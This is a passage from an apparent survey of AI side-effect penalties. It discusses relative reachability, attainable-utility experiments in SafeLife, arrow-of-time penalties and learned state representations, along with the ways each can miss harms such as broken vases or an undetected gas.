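In the battery worlds, batteries can't be replaced, so using one is permanent. Relative reachability penalizes this even though, like curing a patient, it is a change people want. The inference method concludes from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run. It also wrongly concludes that she dislikes batteries, because that would explain the missing battery equally well.

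The last row shows the opposite weakness. Alice had no occasion to break the distant vase, so the robot infers almost no preference about it and walks through it. When Shah and colleagues assumed that Alice could have started anywhere, the robot avoided the vase, because some of her possible routes now passed it. Oxygen in the atmosphere is a harder case. People need it, but nobody put effort into keeping it there, so a robot using this method wouldn't infer that they want it.

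Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to make an agent interfere with events because it uses the starting state as its baseline. In the toy train test, the robot inferred no preference about where the train should be and let it run, which is some evidence against this. But the train's movement is reversible, so the test doesn't show what the robot would do about an irreversible event, such as a diner eating sushi.

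The method learns how much each feature matters, but not what the features are. In the vase world, the designers supplied a feature that counts broken vases. Without it, the robot could not have represented Alice's preference.

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the dependence on hand-specified features. A single observed state is too little evidence to learn the features along with the weights. A reward of 1 for exactly that state and 0 for all others would explain it perfectly, but would be useless in the same way as a rule that every air molecule must return to its place.

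They therefore learned the features separately, from a collection of the agent's interactions with the world. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, supplied the compressed description. Other networks learned to run events backwards, by guessing which action and which earlier state had led to a given state. The algorithm then repeated a cycle:

1. Start from the observed state and simulate backwards to a possible past.
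2. Simulate forwards from that past, acting on the current guess about the reward.
3. Raise the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulation, and lower it for those that are more common in the forward one.

If the current guess is that people want broken vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase, but the backward simulation keeps it whole because it has to end in the observed state. The update therefore assigns more value to whole vases.

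Given a single snapshot of a simulated robot balanced on its front leg, the method learned to balance in much the same way, though less steadily. Given ten snapshots of the same robot running forwards, it scored 6,917 on the true reward, while an agent trained directly on that reward scored 13,236.

None of the simulated robots had to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. In the 2019 gridworlds, the researchers used hand-written features again because learned features could not identify the two doors, which are just particular locations in the grid. They expected that the method could also help agents avoid side effects, but didn't test this with learned features.

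In the pendulum experiment, the pendulum fell over almost at once under random control, so the random data contained hardly any examples of a balanced pendulum, and the researchers had to add examples from an expert. Learned features therefore have the same limitation as the reachability estimates, because a network can't learn to describe situations missing from its data.

### One learned goal in SafeLife

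Attainable utility (AU) penalizes changes in how well the agent could do at other goals, so a designer can learn the representation by learning a goal. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, did this in worlds with billions of states.

The worlds come from SafeLife, a test suite that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They wrote that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect the reward, but the side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end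 differ from those that would have been there without the agent.

Turner and colleagues had the agent take 100,000 random steps, then trained an autoencoder to compress the resulting images to a single number, which they used as the score for an extra goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do at this goal. It then started on the real task, with a penalty for any action that changed how well it could do at the extra goal.

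Another version, run on the same tasks, used a cruder goal, a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. The table gives each version's side effects as a share of those caused by an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Goal from the autoencoder | Goal from random pixel weights |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly below 100% |
| remove red cells | about 75% | about 100% |
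| build patterns, more green cells | 63% | slightly above 63% |
| build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

These results are encouraging for AU. With the autoencoder, the agent also earned 11% more reward than the unpenalized agent in the last task, although it earned less in the third. A simpler penalty that counted the cells that differed from the start protected the green cells better in the tasks where nothing moved by itself. When new cells kept appearing, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

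Comparing the two goals comes close to testing representation directly, since the tasks and the form of the penalty stay the same. The results suggest that what the goal measures can matter a lot, as in the first row, or fairly little, as in the third. But the published settings list a penalty weight of 0.001 for the random pixel goal, while the weight for the autoencoder's goal rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The two goals may also produce scores on different scales, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the representation.

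Turner and colleagues also varied the autoencoder, compressing each image to 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Using more numbers usually led to more side effects, probably because the resulting goals were harder to learn. Using four or eight goals instead of one was also disappointing, which surprised them because more goals had helped in small gridworlds. Results also varied a lot with the random worlds. On the first task, nearly the same settings gave 28% of the usual side effects in one experiment and just over half in another.

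The researchers gave the autoencoder no specific information about green patterns, and they reduced its images to brightness, which removed the colours. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes it harder to do well at a wide range of goals, so almost any one of those goals would work in the penalty. This is the claim about random goals from the dispute with Krakovna, and it now has some experimental support.

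The penalty still depends on a representation, because the autoencoder determines which differences between images can affect it. An autoencoder learns to rebuild its input, so it keeps whatever accounts for most of the picture. Suppose a robot's camera image has 10,000 pixels, of which a vase covers 50 and a sliding curtain 3,000. If the network can keep only one number, it will rebuild the image best by recording the curtain's position. The extra goal will then be about the curtain. Breaking the vase won't change how well the robot can move the curtain, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.

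SafeLife may be a favourable case because destroying its green patterns is likely to affect a goal based on the image. The patterns consist of living cells like those the agent works with, and they take up a fair part of what it sees. Objects in a house are less closely connected, so a robot can break a vase without affecting what it can do with the curtains, the lights or the doors.

### The order of events

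Another approach looks for changes that happen in only one direction, without using the list of states or the extra goals. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a network to detect the direction of time, much as people can usually tell whether a film of a falling vase is running backwards. The network gives each state $s$ a score $h(s)$, and training pushes the score to rise over time while discouraging large jumps.

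Take two states, "vase whole" and "vase broken", and let $\Delta$ be the score of the broken state minus that of the whole one. Suppose a share $p$ of the recorded changes between them are breakages and the rest are repairs. With one of the forms of training that Rahaman and colleagues describe, the network in effect chooses $\Delta$ to maximise

$$(2p-1)\,\Delta - \lambda \Delta^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta = \frac{2p-1}{2\lambda}$$

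where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages jumps. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the difference is 1 if vases only ever break and 0 if repairs are as common as breakages. The agent's penalty at each step is $\beta$ times the rise in the score, or 0 if the score falls.

This penalty doesn't saturate. In a small world where the agent moved at random and broke vases by walking into them, the score rose by roughly the same amount for each vase and stayed level when the agent walked without breaking any. A hundred broken vases therefore count about a hundred times as much as one, unlike under relative reachability with equal weights. In Sokoban, the score rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall.

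The result depends on whose behaviour the network learns from. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery. In recordings from a kintsugi workshop, vases arrive broken and leave whole, so $p$ is close to 0 and $\Delta$ is close to −1. An agent trained on these recordings would incur no penalty for breaking a vase and a full penalty for repairing one. The paper therefore uses random behaviour, because an agent that acts at random is very unlikely to repair pottery. However, random behaviour explores little of a complicated world.

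They also tested irrelevant detail, and the results match the earlier examples of the lamp and the clock. The jumps for broken vases remained clearly visible when they added random noise to the state, but adding a clock made the score rise at every step. Suppose the clock adds 0.2 per step and a broken vase adds 1. A detour of six extra steps then adds 1.2, so breaking the vase has the smaller penalty, and raising $\beta$ only strengthens the incentive to break it.

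Whether a process appears to have a direction in time can depend on what the state includes. A ball bouncing around a table without friction looks the same on film played backwards, so the network learns nothing useful from it. Friction slows the ball and makes the direction of time obvious. As Rahaman and colleagues note for a pendulum, friction appears irreversible because the state leaves out the microscopic processes behind it. The method therefore still depends on someone's choice of what to record.

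It has two further limits as a side-effect penalty. A permanent cure raises the score just as a permanent breakage does. The penalty also has no baseline, so the agent doesn't need to simulate inaction, but it has the same incentive to interfere as under the starting-state baseline.

A related method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) compares pairs of states directly. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a classifier is trained on pairs of states within a limited window of time to predict whether a change from one state to the other is more likely than the reverse. *When to Ask for Help* uses its own classifier to estimate whether a robot is in a state it can't recover from, so that the robot can ask a person to intervene.

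*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed window in the 2021 method because it misses slower ways of returning to an earlier state. With a ten-step window, for example, no training pair can link a newly broken vase to a repair that takes twenty steps. The window's length determines how much delay counts as a loss, much as $\gamma_r$ does. The paper also objects to using a single reversibility threshold for all actions, which has to be set again for each environment. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate whose time horizon the designer can change without retraining, and pairs it with an operation that rolls the agent back.

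These newer methods belong mostly to research on robots that practise without anybody resetting their surroundings after each attempt. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (September 2026), a benchmark for such learning, includes reversibility among the dimensions it measures. This research is useful for side effects because it yields estimates of reversibility that don't require a table of all states. However, it mainly concerns whether the agent can keep practising. A robot that has smashed a vase may be able to practise as well as before, so a good result on such a benchmark wouldn't rule out a loss to the robot's owner.

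### Features learned from human tasks

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested a more direct way to get features that matter to people. A household robot that has learned to do people's tasks should have features for the objects involved somewhere in the higher layers of its network, and a designer could define the penalty over combinations of those features. Krakovna hadn't tried this and didn't know how practical it would be.

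*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that agents trained around simulated humans learn about those humans' preferences without being taught them directly, while agents trained without humans don't. A designer can then extract an estimate of how well a given state satisfies people from the agent's network. The paper argues that this estimate should generalize better than human feedback alone, because the agent has encountered many more states than people could label.

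A representation learned from training tasks seems a promising source of features, but it covers only what those tasks required. If a robot is trained to carry boxes past vases and gets the same reward whether or not the vases break, the reward doesn't train it to represent their condition. Its features may therefore omit what a side-effect penalty is meant to protect. Training on a wide range of tasks would help, since some would need an intact vase.

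A robot can learn little from its tasks about things that neither it nor the people judging it can perceive, and no method of learning can make a camera detect the colourless poisonous gas. Allen and colleagues describe a way to learn a state representation without any reward, by training a network to identify which action led from one state to the next and whether two states occurred in succession. In a small gridworld, the learned representation performed as well as features designed by experts. But their theory assumes that each observation identifies the true state of the world, and a camera image doesn't show whether a room contains the gas.

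A learned representation can leave out the gas even when the agent has a gas detector. Suppose an autoencoder receives the 10,000 pixels of the camera image and one reading from the detector. If all the inputs have the same scale and count equally, ignoring the detector adds at most about one ten-thousandth of the largest possible reconstruction error. A network that has to compress its input will probably drop the reading. The agent then has no feature for the gas, so the penalty for releasing it is 0. Human feedback is unlikely to correct this, because people watching a video of the robot won't see the gas either.

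Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that hand-written descriptions of planning problems often lack the symbols needed to represent side effects, because their designers wrote them for one specific task. They expect descriptions learned from data to be richer, but warn that these may also be inaccurate or incomplete.

In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and a beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The side-effect measure counts the goals that the truck's plan puts out of reach for the other agents. It therefore includes losses that relative reachability misses when the agent keeps an option that others lose. The direct route blocks three of the animals' goals, and a plan that includes some cleanup blocks one. If the state description had no symbol for oil, both plans would appear to block none, and the truck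 would have no reason to clean up.

In the gas example, the designer could train the network to predict people's health as well as to reconstruct its input. Keeping the detector's reading would then reduce the network's prediction error, because the reading predicts who will fall ill. But the network can learn that connection only from data in which gas has harmed someone, or from a simulator whose designer already knew the gas was harmful.
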